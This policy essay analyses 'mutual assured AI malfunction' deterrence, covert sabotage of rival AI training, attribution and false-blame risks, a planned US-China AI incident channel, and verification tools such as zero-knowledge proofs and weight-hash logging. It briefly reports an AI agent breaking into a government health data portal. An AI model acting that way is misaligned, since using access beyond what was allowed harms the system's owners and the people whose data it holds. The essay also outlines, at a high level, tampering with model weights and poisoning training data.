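Some strategists think the ability to sabotage AI projects could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it. Each power can threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither should expect to win by racing ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

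In their account, a state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. It could then have insiders tamper with weights or training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the centre itself. They think the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to hide and defend, and wrecking a project is much easier than building one. To reduce the risk of a wider war, they suggest that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection.

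Covert sabotage does not fit well with deterrence. A hidden change slows a project as long as its engineers blame the poor results on bad luck, but in that case their government has received no warning to stop racing. A saboteur who wants to send a warning has to let the victim know who did it, and so gives up deniability. Covert sabotage might still delay a rival's project, as Stuxnet's makers hoped, without persuading the rival to stop trying.

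Jason Ross Arnold argues in *"Superintelligence" Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot see clearly how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so they may miss a real one or attack over an imagined one. A victim of sabotage has a similar difficulty telling an attack from an ordinary fault, because large training runs break down often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3, its large open model, on up to 16,384 processors. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A saboteur who caused one more interruption a week would have raised the total by less than 2%.

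Most interruptions would never come to a minister's attention, but small risks of false blame accumulate. Suppose that two rival states have a combined ten serious failures a year, and that each failure has a 2% chance of leading one government to wrongly blame the other. With these invented numbers, the chance of at least one false accusation over ten years is about 87%. If better records and forensics cut the 2% to 0.1%, the ten-year chance falls to about 10%. A policy of mutual sabotage would probably raise the error rate, since engineers would know that their rival had promised to sabotage their systems.

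The same promise would make it easier for a third party to start a conflict. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a smaller state or some other group provokes two great powers into fighting each other. In the earlier worked example, investigators gave state A a 20% starting probability, and finding code like A's raised it to 50%. If A had publicly threatened to sabotage rival projects, they might start with 40% for A, 30% for a fault, 20% for an insider and still 10% for an imitator. The same planted code would then raise A's probability to 68%, so the forger would cast more suspicion on A with no extra work.

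A government could reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation by acting only on near-certain evidence, but careful saboteurs would then have little fear of punishment. If it publishes the standard of evidence it requires, forgers also learn how much evidence to plant. No standard prevents both mistaken retaliation and unpunished sabotage, although evidence that is hard to fake makes the tradeoff less severe.

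States have often responded to sabotage with restraint. Stuxnet did not lead to open war between Iran and the countries it suspected, and France publicly responded to the refrigerator attack with diplomacy and criminal law. The players in Schneider and colleagues' exercise did not rush to use nuclear weapons either. A mistaken accusation in peacetime is therefore more likely to lead to sanctions and bans on foreign technology than to war. The risk of war is greater if the victim is already in a military crisis, or if its stated policy is to answer sabotage by attacking data centres.

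### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. The summit in Washington that week produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the White House announced afterwards that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", a term both leaders had agreed to use (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the channel and the dialogue but called the subject artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026).

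On 10 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

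President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue.

Relations have meanwhile become more difficult. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the restrictions as one of several threats to the détente. By 1 December, Beijing was accusing Washington of "malicious smearing" over a warning to American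 firms about doing business in China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

The channel suits some incidents much better than others. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other resources in either country. This is realistic, since Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, Washington could not have warned another country about OpenAI's agents until OpenAI chose to disclose the incident.

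After an accident of this kind, the government sending the alert knows more than the one receiving it. But when someone has covertly altered a model, the victim may know almost nothing about who did it, and its alert could sound like an accusation. The table lists what a useful message might contain.

| Incident | Who would send the alert | What the message could usefully say | What the other side could check |
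|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent breaks into foreign systems | The company's government | When it started, which addresses the agent used, and how to block it | Its own network logs |
| A false AI report sets military forces in motion | The government whose forces moved | That the report was wrong and the forces are turning back | Whether they turn back |
| A government finds its model altered by an unknown party | The victim | That it is taking the model offline and accuses nobody yet | Very little |
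| The trail leads to a server in the other country | The victim | Addresses and times, with a request to preserve records | The hosting company's records |

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. A government could therefore report interference without first saying who was behind it. An AI agreement could do the same for military models, if the two sides defined "interference" narrowly enough to exclude the faults that occur every few hours.

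Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. But a communication channel works only if both sides answer, and China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular meetings may help, because they let officials practise talking when there is no crisis.

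The Chinese and US militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). After an encounter at sea, both crews can have film of it and can compare radar tracks. After suspected tampering with a model, one side holds nearly all the evidence, so an agreement to talk does much less to settle the facts.

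### Joint technical investigation

A joint investigation could let the accused state check that evidence, but its findings will persuade only those who trust the investigators. After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden helped South Korea investigate, and the team blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China never endorsed the team's conclusion.

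The procedure chemical weapons inspectors use to test samples would also suit AI models suspected of having been altered. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends parts of a sample, along with control samples, to at least two laboratories it has approved. A laboratory that reports poison in a clean control loses credibility, whichever government it favours.

An international team could give laboratories in several countries the suspect copy, the developer's original and several harmlessly fine-tuned versions, all unlabelled. If three laboratories independently picked the suspect copy from a set of ten, the chance that all three had guessed would be one in a thousand. That would be good evidence that the copy was different, but it would not show who had altered it. A laboratory could also pick the right file just because its format was unusual, so the team would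 have to prepare the controls carefully.

The accused state would have to help with attribution, for example by preserving a server or letting investigators interview its owner. An innocent government has some reason to agree. Refusal is only weak evidence of guilt, however, because an innocent government whose spies used the same server for something else could refuse on grounds of national security, just as a guilty one could.

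### Proof without opening the model

A ministry does not want foreign laboratories to have its model, and a developer's weights may be worth billions of dollars. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since they must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

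The operator of an AI model could publish the hash of a file containing the weights and some secret random numbers. This fixes the model without disclosing it. The operator could then prove that any later answer came from that model. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built such a system in *zkLLM*. For a model with 13 billion weights, it produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes in under 15 minutes.

If proving one answer takes a machine 15 minutes, a service with 10 million requests a day would need about 104,000 machines running around the clock to prove them all. An inspector who instead checked 100 random answers each day would need about one machine. If an intruder's model were producing 5% of the answers, that day's checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If the intruder altered only one answer in 10,000, the chance would be about 1%. The operator would also have to record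 its answers before learning which ones the inspector wanted, because otherwise it could prepare honest versions of just those.

In the ship incident, such a proof could have shown Beijing that a specific model produced the false report, and therefore that nobody had invented the report afterwards as an excuse. Like a matching hash, it could not have shown that the model was free of backdoors.

To verify the model's origin, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips periodically record hashes of the weights during training. The developer keeps a record of the run, and inspectors later repeat randomly chosen parts of it in a secure facility to check that the declared data and code produced those weights. They would have to allow for small numerical differences, but they could catch a developer who had swapped in another model halfway through. The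 check would not detect poisoned documents that the developer had unknowingly included in the declared data.

Shavit's scheme also needs chips that both governments trust to keep accurate records. For many American models, those chips would come from Nvidia, which China's regulator summoned over its H20 chip.
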